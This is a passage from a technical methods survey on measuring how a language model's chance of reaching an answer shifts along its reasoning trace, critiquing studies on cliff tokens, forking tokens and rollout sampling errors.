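Ko and colleagues also measured how many sharp drops are missed when the chance of a correct answer is estimated only at widely spaced tokens. They define a cliff token as one where the estimated chance falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin of 1.645 standard errors. They tested every token in 1,610 traces and found 709 cliff tokens. They then applied the same threshold to the drop between the two ends of longer chunks. The four-token chunks that passed the threshold contained only 40.7% of the cliff tokens. That share fell to 37.9% for chunks of eight tokens, 35.9% for 16 and 34.5% for 32.

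The researchers attribute the misses to drops that reverse within the chunk. Such reversals should hide many more drops in long chunks than in short ones, yet the share found barely depends on chunk length. Noise in the original labels would explain this better, because a chance drop usually disappears when the comparison uses rollouts from other prefixes, whatever the chunk's length. Even if the value stayed at 0.50, their test would flag about 0.3% of tokens. At that rate, about 150 tokens near 0.50 in each trace would be enough to produce the 0.44 cliff tokens per trace they found.

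Chance can't account for all of the cliff tokens. The researchers drew new rollouts before and after the first cliff token in each wrong trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, the success rate was 0.60 before the token and 0.23 after it. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, it was 0.38 before and 0.36 after, even though a drop had to be at least 0.18 to be flagged. That last result comes from only four traces, but it is what we would expect if the flags were mostly noise. Wide spacing therefore probably misses a smaller share of real drops than the 59% to 66% in their comparison.

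### Sampling coarsely first

A researcher can vary the spacing between sampled points. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (Graf and Thuot, 2026) analyses a search that chooses where to sample as it goes. The search first compares the ends of each half of the range, then of each quarter, each eighth and so on, and flags the intervals whose ends clearly differ. It then narrows each flagged interval by repeatedly cutting it in half.

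Halving saves the most work when a jump has to be located precisely, because doubling the precision takes only one more round, while it would take twice as many positions on a fixed grid.

The search can also find changes that cancel out, such as the earlier example of a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 at step 91 that reverses at step 111. The midpoint, step 100, falls between the two changes, so its value differs from the value at each end by 0.20. About seven rounds of halving on each side then locate the changes.

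Short-lived changes are the most expensive to find. Graf and Thuot show that the number of samples needed for detection grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (s × jump²),

where s is the distance to the nearest other change, as a share of the whole range. If the rise in the example lasted five steps instead of 20, detecting it would take about four times as many rollouts. The theory assumes flat stretches with sharp jumps between them. On a gradual climb, the halving would end at some arbitrary step along the way.

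Coarse sampling saves the most compute early in the trace, where rollouts are longest. Ko and colleagues estimate that running N rollouts from each of T tokens generates about NT²/2 tokens in total. Rollouts from the first half of the trace account for three-quarters of that. A sensible plan is to start with widely spaced cuts, smooth the results, and then use the remaining compute on closely spaced cuts wherever two neighbouring estimates clearly differ.

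### Where the smoothed curves fail

Smoothing helped least where the real changes were largest. Near forks, it improved on the unsmoothed data mainly at moderate changes, with a threshold of 0.10. The advantage disappeared for larger changes, and at the very largest, smoothing did slightly worse. The test for larger forks was preregistered (its design was fixed in advance) and had enough data to detect a worthwhile gain.

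One possible reason is that some large forks take a few tokens instead of one, as Bigelow and colleagues saw in their 2024 study. Suppose the value is 0.25, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.75 at successive tokens. If smoothing merges the second position with the flat stretch before it, the estimate there is wrong by about 0.17. An unsmoothed estimate from 30 rollouts would be wrong by about 0.07 on average.

Some of the moderate forks may also be noise. If the true value stays at 0.50 and each estimate uses 200 ordinary rollouts, two neighbouring estimates will still differ by 0.10 or more in almost 5% of pairs, but by 0.15 or more in only 0.3%. If the researchers marked the forks directly from such differences, a threshold of 0.10 would produce a fair number of false forks.

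The uncertainty intervals are also much too narrow. The 90% intervals contained the reference value in only 48% to 64% of cases. If the errors are roughly normal, they must be 1.8 to 2.6 times as large as the intervals imply. Part of the gap could come from noise in the reference. If the intervals ignored this noise, and the reference and the smoothed estimate were equally precise, coverage would fall from 90% to about 76%. The rest probably comes from treating rollouts at neighbouring positions as if they had the same outcome distribution, which makes the sample seem larger than it is. Anyone reporting an interval for a smoothed curve should first check its coverage on held-out rollouts.

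The results may not extend to other kinds of questions, because these are multiple-choice with short rollouts, which leaves few possible answers and little text in which to change course. A long mathematics trace can backtrack several times and may end in any number. In one of the DeepSeek examples, the fork is a point where the continuations stop producing an answer at all, so the change is in whether the model finishes rather than in which answer it gives.

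The ruptures bug described earlier had little effect on the final results. When the researchers deliberately used the least-squares cost, the finished method kept 97% to 100% of its improvement, probably because cross-validation chose a penalty to suit the cost. A researcher who copied a fixed penalty from another study would not have this protection. In the 2024 study, the change point software rescaled nearly flat curves and then reported tiny movements as changes. The researchers reduced these false alarms by adjusting the noise setting and adding a little artificial noise to the curves.

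Silico, an AI agent, carried out the *Forking Fast* research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as an agent that plans and runs experiments and returns the results. Others can easily repeat the replicate measurements and the comparisons with held-out rollouts, so readers don't need to rely on the agent's judgement.

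### When to stop adding rollouts

Ordinary significance tests are valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance, rather than sampling until the curve looks smooth or a jump becomes significant. Suppose a researcher tests whether an answer's probability differs from 0.50, and repeats the test after every 10 rollouts up to 200. Even if the probability is exactly 0.50, a test at the 5% level will come out significant at least once about a quarter of the time.

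Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe a kind of test that works like a series of fair bets and stays valid no matter when the researcher stops. It can be adapted to check whether a step raised the value. The researcher starts with a score of 1 and draws rollouts in pairs, one from just before the step and one from just after it. The researcher multiplies the score by 1.5 if only the later rollout reaches the chosen answer, multiplies it by 0.5 if only the earlier one does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the step didn't raise the value, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

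For a real jump from 0.50 to 0.80, the score typically reaches 20 after about 32 pairs. If the researcher runs this test at all 199 steps, the score must reach 3,980 to keep the overall error at 5%, and reaching that takes about 89 pairs. The researcher has to choose the steps and the multipliers before seeing these rollouts.

Extra rollouts on the same trace help little when the conclusion is about the model in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the correlation between Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the same mathematics prompt and found 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME. By the formula given earlier, even an unlimited number of rollouts on one prompt estimates the model's average no more precisely than two or three rollouts on separate prompts. If the only limit is the total number of rollouts, the best plan for estimating that average is one rollout per prompt.

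Measuring the average real movement along traces requires more than one rollout per prefix, because the researcher has to estimate the noise. With n rollouts per prefix, the noise in one trace's corrected total shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the true differences between traces stay the same. For traces of 200 steps with values near 0.50, the best number of rollouts per prefix is about 12/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the true totals across traces. If τ is 0.3, that is about 40 rollouts per prefix, and any remaining compute should go to more traces.

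These results lead to a rule for when to stop sampling. Before sampling, the researcher chooses the quantity that the conclusion depends on and the smallest difference, d, that would change the conclusion. The researcher then collects rollouts in two separate sets and stops when the standard error of that quantity is no more than d/2.8, the threshold for 80% power used earlier. A planned comparison of two prefixes with values near 0.50 and d = 0.30 takes 44 rollouts per prefix.

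Stopping earlier makes sense if more rollouts can't fix the problem. If the two sets differ by more than a simulation of independent draws predicts, the sampling may have a fault and should be checked. If the size of a jump is clear but its position is not, adding cuts around it can help locate it. If the curves are precise but differ widely from one trace to the next, it is more useful to sample more traces.

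## Testing sensitivity to tokens the model did not choose

A curve smoothed by hundreds of rollouts can still hide a token that would have reversed the answer, because each point averages over everything the model might write next, as in the head-of-state example.

### What the average hides

Suppose the model writes one token with probability 0.95, after which the value is 0.80, and another with probability 0.05, after which it is 0.10. The value before the choice is

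0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765.

Writing the likely token raises the value by only 0.035, but swapping it for the unlikely one lowers the value by 0.70. Detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 2,200 rollouts per prefix. The effect of the swap is much easier to detect, because a researcher can add each token to the prefix by hand, and ten rollouts after each token reveal the difference more than 80% of the time.

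The effect of replacing a step, given earlier as advantage / (1 − p), is a difference between two probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1. The advantage of a token with probability p is therefore at most 1 − p in either direction. For example, a token that the model was 95% likely to write can raise or lower any answer's probability by at most 0.05.

The limit on real movement restricts how many such positions a sampled trace can contain. In the example, the average squared shift is

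0.95 × 0.035² + 0.05 × 0.665² = 0.0233.

The squared shifts along a sampled trace add up to at most 0.25 on average, so a trace can have at most about ten such positions on average. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, keeping the value at 0.80 after the likely token and 0.10 after the unlikely one.

| Probability of the unlikely token | Rise when the model writes the likely one | Most such positions per sampled trace, on average |
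|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.14 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.035 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 510 |

A long trace could therefore have hundreds of places where a one-in-a-thousand token would ruin the answer, but the model would rarely write one of those tokens. In every row, a sampled trace takes the unlikely branch at most 0.5 to 0.6 times on average.

### The *Forking Paths* study

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues measured these hidden alternatives using the same design as *Forking Fast*. They sampled 30 rollouts after each candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, and used a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to extract the final answers. This gave an outcome distribution for each of these tokens, as well as the average used for the ordinary curve.

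They ran this on GPT-3.5 with about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, which cost roughly $500 in total. They analysed the results in two ways.

Their change point analysis looks for abrupt changes in the ordinary curve. It can miss some changes because it first reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. For example, if three answers are equally likely at the start, certainty in answer A and certainty in answer B are equally far from the starting distribution, so a sudden switch from A to B would not change the number.

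Their survival analysis uses the candidate tokens directly. It borrows the term "survival rate" from medical statistics, where it means the share of patients still alive after a given time. Here a "failure" means sampling a token whose outcome distribution is far from the greedy token's. The *hazard* at a position is the total probability of the tokens that would count as failures, and the survival rate is the probability of sampling the whole response without a failure. The researchers measured distance as the square root of the summed squared differences (L2 distance) and set the threshold at 0.6. With two possible answers, each answer's probability must differ by more than 0.42 between the two distributions for a token to count as a failure.

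| Task | What the model does | Responses with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracks whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
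| StoryCloze | Writes a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With so few questions per task, chance could explain the differences between the middle rows. The 27% for GSM8K is about eight responses, and its 95% interval runs from 14% to 45%. The gap between LastLetter and CoinFlip is too large for chance to explain. In many LastLetter responses, however, the change comes only when the model writes out the answer, so it doesn't show that an earlier reasoning step was decisive.

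The earlier Mia Sara example shows a fork in the middle of the reasoning. At token 34, writing "Robin" instead of "Mia" leads to a completely different outcome distribution. The model later writes another falsehood, that Mia Sara appeared in the film in question, but by then the answer is settled and the distribution barely changes. When prompted at the end, the model rates its confidence as near certain, although the most common answer appears in only about 40% of responses sampled from the start.

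In the mathematics problem where "(" leads to $3,528 and "by" leads to $504, both answers are wrong. The correct answer, $21, was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through. Both forks in the response occur at an opening parenthesis that introduces a detail the solution doesn't need.

Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks are simply places where the model wrote an unlikely token. They found a slight correlation in the opposite direction, and many of the clearest change points fell on tokens the model was very likely to write. But a token with a probability of 0.98 can't change any answer's probability by more than 0.02, so those change points must be false alarms, accumulations of small changes, or real forks assigned to the wrong token. It would be easy to be off by one position, because the estimate at each position averages over the tokens the model could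 write there, and the effect of the written token first appears in the next estimate.

### Can the survival rates be right?

The survival formula printed in the paper is

survival = 1 − (product of the hazards).

The standard formula is

survival = product of (1 − hazard) over all positions.

If three tokens each have a hazard of 0.1, the standard formula gives 0.9³ = 0.729 and the printed formula gives 0.999. The printed formula's value never falls as the response gets longer, and it equals 1 as soon as any token has a hazard of zero. The paper's curves fall, so the researchers probably calculated them with the standard formula and misprinted it.

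Sampling noise would not produce low survival rates at this threshold. If two tokens lead to the same even split between two answers, estimates from 30 rollouts each will differ by more than 0.6 in only about 0.1% of comparisons. In a 150-token response where the alternatives have an average total probability of 0.04 at each position, false failures would lower the survival rate only from 1 to about 0.99 if no token had any effect.

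Noise matters more for tokens with moderate effects. A token with a true difference in probability of 0.35, below the cutoff of 0.42, will still count as a failure nearly 30% of the time. The survival rates therefore reflect some true changes smaller than the cutoff.

A more serious problem is the way the paper says it counted the answers. Its formula weights each sampled continuation by that continuation's own probability. But sampling already takes probability into account, since a continuation that is twice as likely turns up twice as often. Weighting it again counts the probability twice. (The weights would be correct for a complete list of distinct continuations, each included once.)

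Suppose half of all rollouts reach answer A through ten texts, each with probability 0.05, and the other half reach answer B through 100 texts, each with probability 0.005. A plain count gives 50% for each answer on average. With the extra weights, each rollout that ends in A counts ten times as much as one that ends in B, and the estimate for A approaches 91%.

The weights also leave most of the rollouts with little influence on the estimate. The probability of a long text is a product of many token probabilities, so it varies enormously between samples. If the natural logarithms of the 30 probabilities have a standard deviation of 2, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from five equally weighted rollouts. If the standard deviation is 5, which is plausible for continuations of 100 tokens or more, one rollout usually dominates and the effective number of rollouts is below two.

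In the 150-token response where no token has any effect, the survival rate would be about 0.5 with an effective sample of five rollouts and about 0.05 with an effective sample of one. The published averages of 0.13 to 0.33 lie between these, so the weighting alone could have produced rates that low.

It isn't clear whether the researchers applied the weights. *Forking Fast* describes them in almost the same words, but its variance formula uses only the next-token probabilities, and the measured noise matches independent, equally weighted rollouts. The 2024 paper reports that most responses had a survival rate below 0.2 at every threshold up to 0.9. This would happen if one rollout dominated each estimate, because two estimates would then either agree completely or differ by 1.41. Real forks between near-certain answers would produce the same pattern. Recounting the stored samples with equal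 weights would settle the question.

The CoinFlip result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The curves for this task were mostly flat, and the researchers concluded that the model was certain of its answer from the start. If one answer has a probability of at least 0.98 at every position, any token that lowers it by 0.42 must itself have a probability below 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.048. The study excluded tokens that unlikely, so the survival rate for such a response should be exactly 1. The average survival rate was 0.20, so at most one response in five can have a rate of 1.

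The individual forks are better supported than the survival rates. At token 34 the whole curve changes and stays changed. One badly weighted estimate would not cause that. The low average survival rates should not count as evidence that GPT-3.5 was usually one likely token away from a different answer.

### Uncertain tokens are not always important

Measuring outcomes after every alternative is expensive, so many researchers look instead for positions where the model is unsure what to write. They measure this with *entropy*, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

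entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens).

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". About half of all tokens in its data had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "because".

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the next tokens, not on what happens after them. A choice between two equally likely synonyms has an entropy of 0.69 and would be in the top 20%, although it changes nothing. The choice between the 95% and 5% tokens has an entropy of only 0.20 and would be left out, although it can change the value by 0.70.

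*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) makes the same objection, giving "company" and "company's" as an example of likely tokens that mean nearly the same thing. Its method uses entropy only to select candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens and generates continuations to see whether the outcome changes. This avoids false forks between synonyms but still misses forks where the alternative token is unlikely.

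Other comparisons suggest that entropy selects many unimportant tokens. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function, though most planning tokens did have high entropy. But it classified tokens by meaning, and a token can affect the answer without being part of a plan. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect on accuracy directly by replacing some of a model's tokens with tokens from a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing the positions by entropy worked less well than choosing them by how much the two models' probabilities differed.

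Some methods continue from alternative tokens to a final answer but sample too few continuations to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a correct greedy response, replaces one token with each of its most likely alternatives, and completes each version greedily. The token counts as critical if every alternative leads to a wrong answer. Each alternative gets only one continuation, so a wrong answer could come from a prefix where 60% of sampled continuations would have reached the correct answer.

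### Measuring many alternatives with 128 rollouts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, drew many more samples. Their main dataset covers 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one trace per problem, they picked one of the 5% of positions with the highest entropy. They then drew 128 rollouts after each token that had a probability of at least 1% at that position, for a total of 347,520.

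On average, the success rates after the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points, and in 90% of cases the gap was no more than 14.1 points. Much of this could be noise, because picking the highest and lowest of several estimates exaggerates the gap. If five tokens all have a true success rate of 0.50, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points, or about 8 points if the true rate is 0.20 or 0.80.

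To check for real differences, Yang and colleagues simulated the same rollouts 5,000 times, assuming that all tokens at a position had equal values. Every simulation showed less variation than the real data, so some of the differences are real. But the test doesn't show that they are large. With this many positions, a typical real difference of one to two percentage points would probably be enough to produce this result.

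They also report more than 90% confidence in the direction of the difference for all 729 pairs of tokens that were at least eight points apart. That calculation doesn't account for the pairs having been selected for their large differences. The 729 pairs are 13% of all pairs with different estimates. If all true values were equal, about 19% of pairs near 0.50, and about 10% of pairs near 0.20 or 0.80, would be that far apart by chance.

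A split-half test with 64 rollouts in each half would measure the gap between the best and worst tokens more fairly, because the measured gap would average zero if the tokens were all equivalent.

A separate experiment suggests that the small differences can add up. Yang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity to guess which token had the higher value. They then let it choose tokens at up to 64 uncertain positions in new traces on 100 other problems. The success rate rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%.

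Even with the noise included, these gaps are usually far below the 42 points needed for a failure in the survival analysis. Most uncertain choices in these traces therefore had little effect on their own. A few choices in each trace could still be decisive, since a long trace has many uncertain positions and the researchers examined only one.

### Sharp drops at nearly certain tokens

*Cliff Tokens* provides another way to see how much noise gets into such results. Ko and colleagues sorted their 709 cliff tokens into three main types:

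- *Deterministic* cliffs are tokens that the model was more than 99% likely to write.
- *Uncertain* cliffs are also the model's top choice, but with more competition from other tokens.
- *Sampled-off* cliffs are tokens other than the top choice.

A deterministic cliff, where the flagged token had a probability above 0.99, can't be a real sharp drop. Such a token can't lower the value by as much as 0.01, but a cliff is flagged only when the estimated drop is at least 0.18. The deterministic cliffs, which number about 207 or 29% of the total, must therefore come from sampling noise or a fault in the procedure.

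Deterministic cliffs can also be used to estimate how many cliffs of the other types are false flags. Deterministic tokens make up 64% to 78% of all tokens, depending on the model. If false flags are equally common at every kind of token, dividing the number of deterministic cliffs by that share gives the total number of false flags.

| Model | Cliff tokens | Deterministic | Estimated false flags |
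|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 46 | 67 (69%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 32 | 43 (60%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 37 | 58 (46%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 38 | 49 (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 28 | 42 (33%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16 | 22 (23%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 10 | 13 (12%) |

Ko and colleagues' new rollouts around the first cliff token in wrong traces show a similar pattern, though the estimates are rough. On the two easier problem sets, the average drop was 0.20 to 0.37 for the Llama models and 0.02 to 0.25 for the others.

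The share of deterministic cliffs grows with model size, and the researchers conclude that larger models fail less through unlucky sampling and more through errors they make with near certainty. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had fewer real cliffs, so noise made up more of the total. This would also help explain why training a model to avoid deterministic cliffs improved its accuracy less than training it to avoid the other types.

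Cliffs at tokens that were not the model's top choice are more convincing. Such tokens make up only 2.5% to 4.8% of all tokens but 18% to 62% of cliff tokens. We would expect this if many forks produce a large change in value only when the model takes the unlikely branch. In the example where the likely branch has a value of 0.80 and the unlikely branch 0.10, 95% of traces show a rise of 0.035 and the other 5% show a drop of 0.665.

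For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues also replaced all 17 sampled-off cliff tokens with the model's top choice, and the success rate went up in 15 cases. This result probably overstates the effect of the swaps, because the test had selected these tokens for their low estimated success rates and the paper doesn't mention new rollouts for the original tokens. If there were none, even an equally good replacement would usually seem better. A fair comparison would draw new rollouts after both tokens.

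## Finding errors that more rollouts do not remove

Some of the sharp drops that Ko and colleagues found at nearly certain tokens may come from a fault in the procedure. More rollouts would remove sampling noise but leave the fault untouched. If a fault pushes the estimate of a value near 0.50 off by 0.05, the typical total error is

√(0.05² + 0.25/n).

The error is 0.104 with 30 rollouts and 0.052 with 1,000, and it never falls below 0.05. More rollouts make the curve smoother, but it converges to the wrong values.

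Replicates and split-half tests miss errors that both sets of rollouts share. An error that is the same at every prefix moves the whole curve and mostly cancels when we subtract neighbouring values. Errors that change along the trace are more dangerous because they create shifts that look real.

### Rollouts that stop before an answer

Researchers usually set a length limit for rollouts. If a step starts a long calculation, more rollouts hit the limit, and the shares of all answers can fall together. In *Forking Fast*, the limit was 400 tokens per continuation for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. At the DeepSeek fork where continuations stop producing an answer, the model may have begun to ramble, or it may only have needed more tokens. Plotting the share of unfinished rollouts shows whether it rises at the fork, and continuing those rollouts past the limit shows how they would have ended.

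A short token limit can also distort a whole curve. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether a trace is more likely to be correct if the spread of sampled answers never grows from one step to the next. Completions were limited to 150 tokens, while full traces averaged 235 tokens in about five steps. If the steps are equally long, a completion from the end of the first step needs nearly 190 tokens, so many early completions were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The program took a number from the end of the text as the answer, but in an unfinished completion that number may be an intermediate result. Such numbers could make early answers look more varied than they were, and the measured spread would then shrink along the trace even if the model's outcome distribution never changed.

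### When 2% of rollouts are cut off

A researcher draws 1,000 rollouts per step in a flat stretch of the 200-step example, where the true value is 0.80. At step 150, 20 of them hit the length limit, and none do at any other step. The estimate at step 150 depends on how the researcher treats those 20 and on how they would have ended without the limit.

| How the 20 would have ended | Count them as wrong | Leave them out |
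|---|---|---|
| Like the other rollouts | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| All in the chosen answer | 0.780 | 0.796 |
| None in the chosen answer | 0.800 | 0.816 |

The error is at most 0.02, because neither treatment can move the value by more than the share of rollouts cut off. This much truncation can't make the value jump by 0.10.

It can badly distort a KL score, though. If the researcher counts "no answer" as a separate outcome, and its probability is 2% at step 150 and zero at step 151, the resampling importance of step 151 is infinite. Adding one to every count lowers this to 0.044, but chance alone would produce only about 0.002. A real drop in value from 0.80 to 0.67 would give the same score, so step 151 could rank among the most important in the trace even though it did nothing.

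The remedy is to continue the 20 unfinished texts from where they stopped. Replacing them with new rollouts that happen to finish would favour short solutions.

Saving the reason for each missing answer lets researchers recount the results later. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records wrong answers, unreadable answers and failed requests separately, though it counts all three as incorrect when calculating accuracy. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) also treats responses over the token limit as incorrect. That is reasonable for a test score, but in a curve it makes a response that ran out of tokens look like a changed answer.

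### Later prefixes with more room

When every continuation has the same token limit, rollouts from later prefixes can reach a greater total length. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, a rollout from the start must finish by token 1,536, but one from token 1,000 can run to token 2,536. If 15% of the model's responses need a total length between these two limits, the share of finished answers can rise by up to 15 percentage points on average without any change in the reasoning. The curve rises slowly, and the share of unfinished rollouts falls by a matching amount.

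Bachmann and colleagues avoid this by limiting the prefix and continuation together to about 32,000 tokens. Because this limit is the same for every prefix, the average shift along a sampled trace is still zero. Researchers who instead gave every continuation the same limit can often correct the curve without new sampling. They can choose one total length, including the prefix, that all the stored rollouts were allowed to reach, and mark every rollout that passed it as unfinished.

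### Misread answers

A program or a second model has to find the final answer in each rollout. If it misses the chosen answer 2% of the time and wrongly reports it in 2% of other cases, a jump from 0.50 to 0.80 is measured as a jump from 0.50 to 0.788. A constant error rate therefore shrinks real jumps slightly and doesn't create false ones.

False jumps appear when a step changes how the model writes its answer. If the model switches from decimals to fractions, a program that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers will report a fork. *TinyV* (2025) examined correct answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and found that the most common causes of rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation.

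A language model extractor can handle varied formats better, but it may fail where accuracy matters most. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 model-extracted answers and estimated an accuracy of 98–99%. In the one clear error, the model under test had revised its answer partway through, and the extractor missed the revision. Revisions are probably more common near forks, so the extractor's error rate may be above average there. The best check is to read a random sample of rollouts from both sides of every important shift.

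### Different sampling settings

In the head-of-state example, the model writes 2024 with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.1. If the researcher samples base paths at 0.1 and rollouts at 1, the average value for "King Charles" rises from 0.608 to 0.96 at the year, although the average shift should be zero. Zhao used almost this combination, with base paths at 0.1 and completions at 0.7.

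Top-p sampling can remove a branch from the rollouts because it keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to p. If the model writes 2024 with probability 0.97, a top-p of 0.95 removes 2021, and the value before the year becomes 0.98 instead of 0.952. A base path sampled without top-p could still contain 2021, and the curve would then drop at 2021 even though rollouts from before the year could never produce it.

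Averaging the shifts over many sampled base paths, without selecting them by outcome, exposes a mismatch of either kind.

### Prefixes that differ from the original

Software often saves a trace as text, cuts it, and converts the text back into tokens, which may differ from those the model wrote. Many models treat a space and the word after it as one token, so a cut just after the space leaves a separate space token that the model would rarely have written there. The value may jump at that cut and return to its earlier level at the next one.

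Saving the token IDs and cutting between them prevents the problem. A program can then also check that every prefix exactly matches the start of the base path. Comparing text can't confirm this, because different token sequences can produce the same text.

Mistakes in the surrounding format usually shift the whole curve. Chat models use a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In Zhao's tests, leaving it out lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from about 63% to 38%. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that ran the same copy of a small Llama model and differed only in how they handled prompts. Even with greedy decoding, the scores differed by an average of 0.049 on a 0-to-1 scale.

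One simple check is to compare the value at the bare prompt with the model's accuracy on ordinary, uninterrupted responses. Another is to compare accuracy between runs. In Zhao's pilot, the model solved 63% of 300 random GSM8K problems, but in the full run it solved nearly 90% of all 1,319. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so something in the setup probably changed, but the paper doesn't identify what.

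### A different model completing the trace

If one model writes the base path and another completes it, the curve describes how the second model responds to the first model's text. Bachmann and colleagues deliberately gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from the much larger Qwen3-32B, and the smaller model's accuracy rose after as little as 20% of the trace. A researcher who switched models by accident might see a steep rise where the original model's value was flat.

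This can happen without the researcher knowing, because a provider may replace the model behind a name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. If the researcher samples the prefixes in order, an update halfway through creates a sudden, lasting shift that looks like a fork. Sampling in random order scatters the effect across the trace. Repeating one early prefix throughout the collection reveals the change, since its value should otherwise stay the same.

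### Rounding and inference software

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may give identical results for identical batches but still give a different result for the same request in another batch.

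The effect on most tokens is tiny. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large changes occurred where the probability was split among candidate tokens. If the probability of 2024 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, the value for "King Charles" would rise by about 0.047.

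If each rollout has its own independent rounding error, the usual formula for sampling noise applies unchanged, because each rollout is still a yes-or-no draw with the average probability. Rounding errors matter more if every rollout from a prefix shares the same one. This could happen with prefix caching, in which the server processes a prefix once and reuses the result.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how caching affects greedy decoding. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. Cached and uncached runs of Qwen2.5-7B diverged in 37.4% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of caching, because a tiny change can switch which of two nearly tied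 tokens is chosen, while in sampling it only shifts their probabilities slightly.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 AIME problems with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Greedy accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A greedy base path may therefore be impossible to regenerate on another machine, which is a good reason to save it.

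When they averaged sampled runs in BF16 instead, the standard deviation across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. They attribute most of this to rounding, but ordinary sampling could explain it. If p(1 − p) averages 0.10 across the problems, sampling alone would give about 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. With 64 runs, the 32-bit results also varied more than the BF16 ones.

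The choice of inference software can change accuracy far more than rounding does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested the same DeepSeek model on GSM8K with greedy decoding and measured 78.5% accuracy with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama. Three other programs were within 0.3 points of the reference. The paper attributes the variation partly to default settings that change how a program processes token probabilities. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variability users see with default settings can come from the software, and the rest from sampling and differing defaults.

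Using the same program and version for every prefix prevents a false shift partway through the trace. Repeating a few important prefixes in another program, with several hundred rollouts each, shows whether the result depends on the software. Forcing the server to produce identical text is rarely worth the slowdown, because resampling needs only the same probabilities each time. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request requiring identical output cut a server's speed by 56%.

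### One trace or many

A curve can be free of all these errors and still describe only one base path. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each of 30 competition problems. Among the correct traces they analysed from Qwen2.5-7B, 62% had a sharp rise in value. A researcher who analysed only one of these traces could easily have picked one without such a rise.

Step 57 on one path has no counterpart on another, so researchers need a quantity they can measure on every path, such as the value at the halfway point or the largest confirmed jump. Suppose they sample ten paths for one question and estimate each path's halfway value from 200 rollouts. If the estimates have a variance of 0.0908 and sampling noise contributes 0.0008 of that, the variance between paths is 0.09, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30.

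The standard error of the average over the ten paths is then 0.095, and unlimited rollouts on the same paths would barely change it. Spreading the same 2,000 rollouts over 40 paths, with 50 on each, reduces it to 0.048. For a claim about a model, questions differ too:

variance of the average = B/Q + W/(Qm) + N/(Qmn).

Here Q is the number of questions, m the number of paths per question and n the number of rollouts per path. B is the variance between questions, W the variance between paths on the same question, and N the average of p(1 − p). More rollouts per path shrink only the last term.

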